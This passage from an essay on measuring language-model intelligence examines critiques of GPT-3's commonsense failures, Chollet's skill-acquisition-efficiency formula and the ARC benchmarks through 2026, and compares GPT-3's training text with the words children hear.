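| Temperature 0 | 82 | 48 (59%) | 29 (35%) | 5 (6%) |
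| Temperature 0.7 | 75 | 23 (31%) | 41 (55%) | 11 (15%) |

GPT-3 did nearly twice as well at temperature 0 as at the random setting, so the combined success rate of 45 per cent describes neither. Some of the failures at the random setting may also have been bad luck, because each story got only one draw.

The settings also affected what readers of the article saw. In one story, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. At the random setting, GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette kept falling on the floor, then moved on to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The article printed this version. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. Marcus and Davis marked this version as a success, but it appeared only in the full list. They hid nothing, since they linked to the list, but the article was as selective as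 the July demonstrations had been, in the opposite direction.

### Grape juice, a table and a bathing suit

In the prompt for the most famous failure, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis explained that such a phrase often follows sentences like these in ordinary text. They argued that a genuinely intelligent agent would instead work out whether the mixture was safe.

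The full list contains three more versions of this story, with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of grape juice. At temperature 0, GPT-3 continued each one with the drinker going to hospital, and Marcus and Davis counted all three as successes. If their explanation of the grape juice is right, GPT-3 may have continued these stories to disaster regardless of what was in the glass. Counting right answers can therefore overstate a model's understanding as well as understate it.

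The story can also be read as a setup for a poisoning, which is usually why a writer mentions that a drinker cannot smell anything. Gwern advised against irrelevant details in prompts because details in human writing, even in fiction, tend to matter. Someone asked to finish the story might well assume that something was wrong with the juice.

GPT-3 gave a better answer when the prompt asked directly. Marcus and Davis tried a version explaining that some actions have serious consequences and others are fine, then told the same story and offered "dangerous" and "safe" as possible answers. GPT-3 chose "safe". But a random guess would be right half the time, and Marcus and Davis reported no matching question about bleach, which would have shown whether GPT-3 could tell the two drinks apart.

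In the second case, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway, and the prompt ends with "you will have to". At temperature 0, GPT-3's solution was to remove the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. Marcus and Davis pointed out that people tip a table on its side or take off its legs, that removing half a door would be pointless, and that a table saw is fixed to a workbench and cannot cut a standing door. This failure is hard to excuse as storytelling, because each step sounds practical but would not work. At the random setting, however, GPT-3 wrote that you would have to take the table apart, one of the solutions Marcus and Davis had in mind.

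In the third story, a defence lawyer's suit trousers are stained on the morning of a trial. The prompt then adds, after a "however", that the lawyer's bathing suit is clean, stylish and expensive, and was a birthday present from Isabel. In both runs the lawyer decided to wear it to court. Marcus and Davis thought the "however" had led GPT-3 to treat the bathing suit as a real alternative, when in reality a judge might hold the lawyer in contempt. But the prompt itself presents the bathing suit as a good alternative, and a comic writer would have sent the lawyer to court in it too. The continuation at temperature 0 does count against GPT-3, because a bailiff calmly escorts the lawyer to the courtroom, whereas a human writer would probably have had someone notice the bathing suit.

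### What the filter did to the totals

Marcus and Davis call their own totals "essentially meaningless". They designed the stories to be hard for language technology and did not sample them from any larger set. They also tried the stories first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. When the game gave a reasonable continuation, they dropped the story and kept no record of it.

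This makes it impossible to work back from the list to GPT-3's failure rate. Suppose there are 1,000 stories, and the game and GPT-3 each fail on 10 per cent of them. The filter throws away the 900 that the game handles and keeps the other 100. If the two systems fail independently, GPT-3 fails on 10 of the remaining 100. If they fail on exactly the same stories, it fails on all 100. GPT-3 is equally good in both cases, but the recorded failure rate is 10 per cent in one and 100 per cent in the other. In general,

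recorded failure rate = (stories on which both fail) ÷ (stories on which the game fails)

and neither number on the right reveals how GPT-3 would have done on the discarded stories. If GPT-3 had failed on 45 of the 100 that remained, its failure rate over all 1,000 could be anything from 4.5 per cent, if it would have handled every discarded story, to 94.5 per cent, if it would have failed on every one. Two versions of the same model probably find many of the same stories hard. If so, GPT-3 would have done better on the discarded stories than on the others, and the list exaggerates how often it failed on the stories Marcus and Davis wrote.

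Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote about language models, pointed out that if the game and GPT-3 had been identical, the list would contain only failures. GPT-3 succeeded in 71 runs, so either the game was a poor stand-in or chance played a large part in what each system wrote. Gwern listed several differences. The game's developers had trained their version further on adventure stories and blocked some tokens, and the game used only about the last thousand tokens of a story. Its first reply to a user's own prompt came from GPT-2, to stop people from getting free access to GPT-3 through the game. Marcus and Davis may therefore have selected some of their stories because a different model failed on them.

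They discouraged anyone from using the list to measure progress, but *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) compares the list's totals with those of a later version of GPT-3.

### What counts as a wrong continuation

Nostalgebraist found the grading even stranger than the selection. In one story, a restaurant serves you cold soup without a spoon and you try to drink it with your eyeglasses. GPT-3 had you ask your neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. Nostalgebraist replied that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either, and that a surreal opening invites a surreal continuation. In another run at the random setting, the person drinking the grape juice stopped after seeing the look on a brother's face. Marcus and Davis objected that the brother had no reason to look concerned, but GPT-3 was continuing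 a story that could have explained his concern later.

Marcus and Davis asked GPT-3 to continue texts and then graded it as if it had been answering questions. Many of the failures they listed also depend on where the continuation stopped, since a longer one has more opportunities to go wrong. In ten of the 70 failures, they acknowledged in their comments that the continuation began correctly and went wrong afterwards. For example, GPT-3 correctly had you move a sack of potatoes to reach the flour underneath, but then had you discover that someone had stolen the butter.

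Marcus and Davis did not always grade harshly. They did not penalise GPT-3 for repeating the prompt at temperature 0. In another story, you have to post an eight-inch plate and own only a twelve-inch box. GPT-3 wrote that the box was too small but also that you would need a lot of packing material to fill the empty space, and they marked this contradictory answer as a success.

Nostalgebraist's objection does not cover every failure either, because some continuations make no sense in any genre of fiction. In one prompt, two children, Chloe and Alexander, go for a walk, and Alexander points out a cat to Chloe, who goes to pet it. GPT-3, at temperature 0, continued that Chloe was not aware that Alexander had seen the cat. In another, seven people go to a party, two get bored and two go out for beer. In both runs of this prompt, GPT-3 wrote that only Amy and David were left and omitted George.

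### Presence and absence

Gwern's objection applied to every list of this kind. Gwern argued that one successful prompt can prove that GPT-3 has some knowledge, but failed prompts cannot prove that the knowledge is missing, because a failure may come from a badly written prompt or unsuitable settings. Gwern compared the critics to a psychologist who gives an intelligence test to a child who dislikes them, since the child can easily fail on purpose but is very unlikely to do brilliantly by accident. A few people in surveys will also agree that lizard people rule the earth, and such answers are not taken as evidence that people cannot think.

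Michael had defended GPT-2's wrong sums in a similar way. In an exchange with GPT-3 that illustrates the point, a user had the model play the physicist Stephen Hawking and asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each. "Hawking" answered eight. Someone who read only that reply would have recorded a failure, but GPT-3 went on to write the user's next line, which politely corrected Hawking and gave the answer as three.

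Settings can also hide a right answer. Temperature 0 picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose the most likely first token has a probability of 40 per cent and leads equally often to two wrong answers, so each has a probability of 20 per cent. The right answer starts with a different token, which has a probability of 35 per cent and always leads to that answer. Temperature 0 gives a wrong answer every time. But if a program draws 20 answers at temperature 1 and keeps the one with the highest overall probability under the model, it will almost always find the right one. The commenter who defended GPT-3 against Lacker's readers said that some widely shared errors were of this kind. Marcus and Davis's runs can't show how common such errors were, because they kept one continuation per setting and didn't rank continuations by probability.

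But a success proves less than Gwern's rule suggests. If a question has two possible answers and a model guesses, the chance that at least one of five prompts gets the right answer is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. Someone who keeps rewording the prompt until the answer is right also supplies information, because they have to know the answer to know when to stop. Fixing the prompt first and then trying many new questions gives better evidence of ability. Sabeti did this with nonsense questions, and OpenAI did it with arithmetic, where lucky guesses could not explain GPT-3's correct three-digit sums.

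Under Gwern's rule, nobody ever has to admit that an ability is missing either, because someone may always find a better prompt. Likewise, no number of passed tests would refute Koller's claim that a text-only system must eventually fail one. In practice, each serious but failed attempt by competent people to elicit an ability makes it more likely that the ability is missing. Marcus and Davis made few such attempts, partly because they had to use GPT-3 through someone else's account.

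Marcus and Davis anticipated that defenders would find wordings that work and conclude that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along. They replied that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wordings those are. Someone who doesn't already know whether a mixture is poisonous can't tell a good prompt from a bad one by checking GPT-3's answer.

One of Marcus and Davis's arithmetic problems illustrates both positions. The prompt described a court that draws 60 potential jurors and releases 38, and ended with "resulting in a jury of". GPT-3 continued with twelve. Marcus and Davis then found an extra space at the end of the prompt, which had changed how the text divided into tokens. Without it, GPT-3 correctly answered 22. Gwern could fairly say that the first failure revealed nothing about GPT-3's ability to subtract, though Marcus and Davis could reply that nobody should rely on a system that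 can fail because of an extra space.

### Reliability and ability

Marcus and Davis were right that GPT-3 was unreliable, and their haphazard method hardly matters here. A critic needs only some ordinary-looking inputs that produce confident nonsense, and a reason to think users could not spot the problem beforehand, to show that a system is unsafe to trust with advice about mixing drinks. The lists supply both. Most of GPT-3's defenders did not deny that it was unreliable, and their advice on how to word prompts and choose settings tended to confirm it.

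The evidence about ability is much weaker. Of the 75 stories that ran at both settings, GPT-3 succeeded twice on 18, failed twice on 21, and succeeded once and failed once on 22. The other 14 had at least one flawed continuation. A single run of any of those 22 stories could have suggested either that GPT-3 could handle the problem or that it couldn't. The double failures are more informative, especially where they share a theme. GPT-3 failed all eight runs about an astronaut on the Moon during an eclipse, though many adults would also struggle to work out what the astronaut sees. Its failure to keep track of George is more revealing, because that task takes no special knowledge. But in both runs of a similar story about four sailors in a bar, GPT-3 correctly named the two who stayed behind.

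This pattern doesn't fit Marcus and Davis's description of GPT-3 as a system that cuts and pastes variations on text it has seen and learns "correlations between words, and nothing more", but it doesn't refute the description either, since correlations can be simple or very elaborate. Marcus and Davis were more careful in their notes on the full list. When GPT-3 correctly called a photograph a fake because one artist in it had died ten years before another was born, they warned against concluding that it had compared the dates, and suggested systematic tests. In a similar story at the random setting, GPT-3 dated a photograph of the composer Erik Satie to the year after his death.

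Their doubt about general intelligence depended on the claim that GPT-2 had suffered from the same weaknesses and that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". In fact, the number of parameters had grown about a hundredfold, and the training text about fourteenfold. More importantly, they did not run their stories on GPT-2, so their list cannot show how much had changed between the two models. Gwern had tried Marcus's old GPT-2 questions on GPT-3 and reported that it handled them well, but that comparison was also selective, since it began with questions that GPT-2 had failed. A fair measure of progress would require choosing the questions before anyone had seen the answers and using the same wording for models of different sizes.

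## 2019 to 2026: skill versus efficiency at learning new skills

The disputes over GPT-3's mistakes were about how many things it could do. Six months before OpenAI published the model, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that no such count shows how intelligent a system is. He pointed out that developers can raise a system's skill at almost any task by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data, but neither necessarily makes the system better at anything new. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns tasks that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

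Chess was one of Chollet's examples. People need planning and analysis to play chess well, so researchers in the 1970s expected a champion program to need these abilities too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but its makers found that they had learned little beyond how to build a chess program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, but Deep Blue did not need to be, because its engineers had done the learning for it.

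Training data can give a program skill that engineers would otherwise have to build in. For example, a program could play a video game using a table of millions of situations, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar one in the table and play that move. With enough entries it would play very well, but it would be no better prepared for a different game. Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 resembled this table. He allowed that later methods might generalise further, but said that high scores alone would not prove it.

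### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The scope is the set of tasks that count. For human-like intelligence, these are tasks that matter to people. In symbols,

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill required and ω is the value of reaching it. C is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula, so a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time scores lower.

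The other three terms are generalisation difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E). To define them, Chollet uses the length of computer programs. H(S) is the length of S, the shortest program that does the task well enough. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can use x for free. If R is the shortest program that gets everything right in training, then

P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] ÷ H(S)

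GD = H(S | system at the start, R) ÷ H(S)

E = Σ [H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data)] ÷ H(S), summed over the steps of training

P is the share of the solution that the system already contains. E is the relevant new information it receives in training. A slow learner may need the same information many times, and each repetition counts towards E.

GD is the share of the solution that someone would still lack if they had the system and the simplest rule that fits the training data. Suppose the training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule is that numbers above zero are true. If −0.1 then turns out to be true, that rule fails, and storing both points and giving each new number the label of the nearer one would have worked better. A task with no such surprises has a GD of zero and contributes nothing to the score.

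Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill at a task with a GD of 0.6. One needs an experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other needs an experience of 1.1, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. The first therefore counts as four times as intelligent on this task.

Nobody can calculate these values for GPT-3 or for a person, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. Chollet presents it as one useful definition among many. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, expresses doubt that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence. Chollet also grants that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the task done.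 This matters for forecasts because, if general intelligence means doing most economically valuable work, developers might achieve it by adding one skill after another.

### GPT-3 by this standard

Chollet applied the idea to GPT-3 in 2020. He said that its apparent reasoning reproduced patterns from its training data and would break down in a new situation. Its text was plausible, but nothing ensured that it was true or even consistent, and he expected a larger version to write more plausible text with the same flaws. He also expected developers to run out of data, since OpenAI had already used much of the web and could not find a hundred times more. He argued that even a model trained on everything ever written would be used in a future that differs from the past. GPT-3, for example, had no information about the coronavirus.

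In the formula, GPT-3's training text can count as experience or, for a task that first appears in a prompt, as prior knowledge. Both are in the denominator, so the text lowers the score, but only to the extent that it is relevant to the task. The size of GPT-3's training data is therefore not an objection in itself. A model trained on the whole web could still score well if it solved problems that the web didn't help with.

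Chollet had designed a set of such problems, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within three attempts. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet took to be nearly innate in people. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private.

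In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one. A much reduced version, with R for a red cell and B for a blue one, might look like this:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | B · · R · | B R · · · |
| Test (a column, read from top to bottom) | B · · R | ? |

"Red moves three cells to the right" fits the first example but not the second. "Red slides along its row until it touches blue" fits both, but doesn't work for the test, where the two cells are in different rows. "Red moves towards blue until they touch" fits both examples and also works for the test, where it gives B R · ·. People find this rule easily because they see the cells as objects that can move and collide. The test needs a broader rule than the examples require, which is what Chollet means by generalisation difficulty.

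Chollet reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle, and that a typical person could solve most of them without practice, but he had not yet tested a proper sample. GPT-3 solved none, according to figures that Chollet gave in 2024 and the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog. In a 2020 competition on Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. It searched through combinations of handwritten grid operations, so in Chollet's terms much of its skill came from priors.

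Two problems with the input may have contributed to GPT-3's score of zero, but neither seems enough to explain a complete failure on puzzles that most people can do. The first is that GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens. A puzzle with three example pairs and a test grid, all of the maximum size of 30 by 30, has 6,300 cells, far too many if each cell takes a token. But most grids are much smaller, and a typical puzzle would fit. The second is that grids typed out as text are an awkward format for a language model, as scrambled words were.

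### Does a prompt teach?

GPT-3's defenders could reply that few-shot prompting looks like just what Chollet asked for, since the model picks up a task from a handful of examples. OpenAI had called language models "few-shot learners" in the title of its paper, and solved examples in the prompt had greatly improved GPT-3's scores on OpenAI's word puzzles. OpenAI also made up the word "farduddle" and defined it in the prompt as jumping up and down very fast. GPT-3 then wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". The word was new, so the model must have got its meaning from the prompt.

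Nostalgebraist (2020) thought this last result more remarkable than most of the others and complained that OpenAI had tried only six such words. The arithmetic convinced him much less. OpenAI's prompts contained 50 solved sums, and he asked what the fiftieth could teach that the forty-ninth had not. If GPT-3 had already learned to add from its training text, the examples only prompted it to use that skill. If it could work out any formal system from examples, that would be a startling kind of general intelligence, but it should then also handle a "fake arithmetic" in which the plus sign means something else. OpenAI had not tried this, and Nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 was finding a skill it already had.

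A commenter objected that Nostalgebraist had missed the main point, that prompting worked better as models grew. Nostalgebraist replied that gains on many individual tests had flattened before the largest model, and that results on others were too noisy to show a trend.

Chollet's formula makes this a question of degree. People who solve an ARC puzzle also reuse ideas they already have, but the formula considers how much of the solution they have to put together themselves. When a prompt asks for ordinary addition, a model that has learned to add already contains nearly all of the solution, so success is weak evidence of intelligence. ARC is close to the test Nostalgebraist had in mind, because every puzzle has its own rule. GPT-3's failure on ARC suggests that its few-shot learning was mostly finding patterns it already had. Its results with made-up words suggest that it could also fit a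 small new piece into a familiar pattern.

### Five years to the first solution

Making models larger barely improved their scores at first. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, solved 5 per cent of the puzzles. In June 2024 Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80 per cent within a year. He added that if one did, people should check how, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory.

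Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the test's spending limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. It was a reasoning model, meaning OpenAI had trained it to write out intermediate steps before answering. Chollet, whose announcement Willison quoted, accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, but he did not consider it generally intelligent because it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC puzzles, though there are only hundreds of these. Chollet put the cost of the cheaper version at $17 to $20 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person, and the organisers later raised their estimate of o3's cost about tenfold.

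Chollet was therefore wrong about the date but at least partly right about the method, because a new kind of training added at least 70 percentage points, compared with five from four years of larger models.

The organisers, a foundation called ARC Prize that Chollet had helped to set up, replaced the test in 2025 with ARC-AGI-2, which they described as having the same format but resisting brute force. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored only 3 per cent on it. That year's competition winner reached 24 per cent at about 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Many of the new systems used what ARC Prize (2025) calls refinement loops, in which a program proposes a solution, checks it and tries to improve it. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent.

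Much smaller systems caught up within weeks. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won the competition with 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Three other teams passed 85 per cent. All of them had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics cards. In that entry, several copies of a language model write programs that transform the grids and test them on the examples, and a further step corrects the candidates. The model has 176 billion parameters before compression, almost exactly as many as GPT-3, so parameter count alone cannot explain why GPT-3 scored zero on an easier version of the test.

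### Games without rules

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the format in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A system gets 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people do.

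The best model scored 0.51 per cent at the launch. In May, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports, two newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still below 1 per cent. By the autumn, the scores depended heavily on the software around the model:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
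| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had noticed the difference in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, but did very badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that these two changes made scores three times higher. The earlier failure was therefore partly due to how little the model could carry forward between moves.

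Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, drew the opposite lesson from GPT-6 Astra's results, crediting the harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test. But the same kind of help had only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and tripling even its 13 per cent on the public games gives only about 40 per cent. Most of the remaining gain must therefore have come from the newer model. Help that goes beyond memory is harder to judge. Zeng and colleagues got about 99 per cent on the public games with software that makes a model write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. They also used a second model to rerun the games that had gone badly, and kept the better result.

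GPT-6 Astra also cost less to run when it played better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the whole test cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and $19,000 in the adapted one. At lower reasoning effort in the standard setup, the model scored worse and cost more because it needed more moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and it invented its own shorthand for the rules of each game.

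### Efficient learning or heavy preparation

There is good evidence that training prepares models for these tests. ARC's data files use digits for colours, and *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025) mentions models that matched digits to the right colours without being told the code, evidently because they had seen ARC material in training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, acknowledges that even carefully made puzzle sets become easier to overfit as developers gather training data aimed at them. Chollet's co-organiser had raised a related worry in 2024, because the public puzzles were freely available online. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* recounts the host's answer that when researchers checked a mathematics test for this problem, many models lost points but the leading ones did not.

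Cheap specialist programs are a more serious problem for ARC as a measure of intelligence. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, got 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, for a few thousandths of a cent each. That is four times o3's score, though the program can do only a tiny fraction of what o3 can. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, and thinks ARC is still unsolved as a test of learning from little data if one excludes large language models and systems that practise on masses of artificial puzzles. Chollet had admitted in 2019 that nobody knew whether success on ARC predicted success at anything else.

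Chollet's test also assumes a short list of innate ideas, and he wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge should not take it. Language models never met that condition. Nobody has measured how much relevant knowledge GPT-6 Astra has when it starts a new game. It takes few actions, so E (experience) in the formula is small, but P (prior knowledge) could be large.

Preparing for the ARC-AGI-3 format cannot teach a system the rules of games that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen. Frieder's system scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 without any training on the test games. It tries a few actions, writes confirmed rules and rejected guesses into files, and consults them later. Everything it learns about a game is in text rather than in the model's parameters, which makes the method a much more elaborate relative of few-shot prompting. Even if GPT-3 could only find patterns it already had,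 these systems can do more. Most plausibly, enormous preparation has given them a fairly general ability to learn small, tidy, rule-governed worlds quickly, but this does not settle whether the ability extends to messier ones. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive and felt vindicated by the model's symbolic shorthand, but did not consider the result proof of general intelligence because nobody knew how robust the ability was.

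### New versions and new forecasts

Chollet planned some of the changes to his test from the start, though replacing a test each time a system passes it looks like moving the goalposts. In 2019 he promised to add puzzles, invited people to look for shortcuts and suggested an interactive version that would count how much feedback a solver needs. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and says that its tests measure the remaining gap. On that view, a system that fails a test people find easy does not yet have general intelligence, but passing shows only that it has closed that particular gap.

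The position is consistent, but it means that no ARC score could establish that general intelligence has arrived. That would require the organisers to run out of things that people learn easily and machines don't. Such things are becoming harder to find. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, whereas GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup after just over five months. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and, according to Faisal, wants it to test the invention of new ideas. Most people rarely invent new ideas, so unless the tasks are modest, the new test may no longer measure a gap between machines and ordinary people.

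In June 2024 Chollet still argued on the Mindscape podcast that language models would never be truly intelligent, although other approaches might succeed. He also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model coped with something new to it. By August 2025 he had shortened his estimate of the time to general intelligence from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to new problems. That points to around 2030, well before the date given by Irpan, who was impressed by GPT-3 and in 2020 saw an even chance of general intelligence by 2045. Chollet still did not accept the scaling hypothesis. He thought that making GPT-3 bigger would not have been enough, but that the ability to adapt had arrived sooner than he expected.

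## 2020 to 2026: how much text GPT-3 needed and how little a child needs

Chollet's complaint about efficiency covered every kind of skill, but there is a simpler version for language. By about the age of five, children speak their first language fluently, having heard only a tiny fraction of the number of words in GPT-3's training data. Sceptics argued that if a system needs thousands of times more language than a child, it does not learn as people do, so its success is weak evidence of human-like intelligence.

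*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) appeared just before GPT-3. Linzen, a cognitive scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, objected that researchers ranked language models by test scores and ignored how much text each model had needed. Google's BERT learned from 3.3 billion words in 2018, and its T5 from about 130 billion a year later. T5 scored more than 20 percentage points higher on a leading test of language understanding, although the two models differed mainly in scale. A person hears fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. A network that learned well from that amount would probably score lower than T5 and attract little interest. Linzen worried that the field was selecting designs that might work well only with far more text than a person encounters.

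Linzen also suspected that needing this much text was connected to some odd mistakes. After training on examples of which sentences imply which others, BERT was likely to treat "the detective followed the suspect" as implying "the suspect followed the detective". Ignoring word order had rarely led to wrong answers on the training examples. People start with strong expectations about which patterns matter, which researchers call inductive biases, and these let them generalise correctly from little evidence. A learner with weaker biases needs more evidence and may still settle on the wrong pattern.

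Brown and colleagues cited Linzen when they conceded how much text GPT-3 needed. But they distinguished between its efficiency during training, which was poor, and its efficiency afterwards, when it works from examples in a prompt. They thought the latter had moved closer to that of people.

### Words per child

At three quarters of a word per token, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 225 billion words.

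Estimates for children vary a lot. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, give two for American homes. Hart and Risley's well-known study found between 3 and 11 million words a year, counting all the speech around the child. A larger and more recent project by Gilkerson and colleagues suggests 2 to 7 million, a range that leaves out the quietest and most talkative homes. Linzen adds a child of an MIT professor, who heard or spoke about 8 million words between the ages of 9 and 24 months, or 6.4 million a year. If each rate stays the same throughout childhood, the comparison with GPT-3 looks like this:

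| Estimate | Words a year | GPT-3's words per word heard by age 5 | By age 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilkerson and colleagues, low | 2 million | 22,500 | 11,250 |
| Hart and Risley, low | 3 million | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| MIT professor's child | 6.4 million | 7,000 | 3,500 |
| Gilkerson and colleagues, high | 7 million | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| Hart and Risley, high | 11 million | 4,100 | 2,000 |

Even a child in the most talkative of these homes would need about 20,000 years to hear as many words as GPT-3 processed. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian lowlands, adults spend about a fifteenth as much time per hour talking to their children as highly educated American parents do, yet the children still learn their language. The table omits the Tsimane figure because it excludes speech the children overhear.

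These numbers are rough. Ten-year-olds also read, for instance, and people talk to babies and nine-year-olds at different rates. But even if the numbers were off by a factor of two or three, GPT-3 would still have had at least several hundred times as many words as any of these children.

### What comes with the words

Children get much more than words when they learn a language, and Bender and Koller had argued in July 2020 that listening alone is not enough. They cited an experiment by Patricia Kuhl in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker. Infants who heard Mandarin through television or audio recordings instead did not learn to distinguish the sounds. Another study they cited mentions in passing that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it.

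Bender and Koller thought the crucial ingredient was joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. In work by Dare Baldwin, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was looking at an object with them, but not from a speaker hidden behind a screen. Toddlers also had larger vocabularies if their parents tended to name whatever the child was already looking at. Babies who followed an adult's gaze while babbling at 10 or 11 months understood more words seven or eight months later.

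The last two findings are correlations, and families that name things more may differ in other ways. Kuhl's and Baldwin's experiments are better evidence, though they concern speech sounds and single words rather than grammar. Together they are good evidence that GPT-3 did not learn as a child does, since its training was more like watching the television than interacting with the visitor. They do not show that passive exposure fails for every learner, and GPT-3 learned to write grammatical English from it alone.

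### Is the comparison fair?

Some defenders of GPT-3 reply that evolution shaped the child's brain over millions of years, so GPT-3's training may need to be compared with all of that history plus one childhood. This seems partly right, because a kitten raised in the same house never learns to talk. But the human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possibilities, which comes to less than a gigabyte, while GPT-3's training text came to 570 gigabytes. Evolution could therefore have given the child good ways of learning, but not a comparable amount of information, and certainly not an English vocabulary. In Chollet's formula, built-in knowledge counts against a learner just as experience does, so including evolution would bring the child's and GPT-3's scores closer without making GPT-3 efficient.

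Researchers can also try to give a network such a head start. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) describes a way to transfer useful expectations about what languages are like from a hand-designed statistical model into a neural network. If this works on a large scale, the gap in efficiency is an engineering problem rather than a permanent difference between brains and networks.

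Others point to how much a child sees. A five-year-old has been awake for more than 20,000 hours, and the raw data reaching the eyes far exceed any collection of text. Linzen had heard this reply before GPT-3 came out and doubted that any plausible amount of other input could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion. Blind children also become fluent speakers, so sight can't be essential, although they still have touch, movement and other people.

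A third objection is that GPT-3 learned much more than a child does. It can translate from French, write a web page and answer most of a trivia quiz, which a five-year-old can't do. Dividing GPT-3's word count by the child's ignores this difference. This is a strong objection to the raw ratio, and it suggests an experiment. If GPT-3 needed most of its 225 billion words to learn facts and rare skills, a model trained on only as many words as a child hears should still learn grammar and everyday words.

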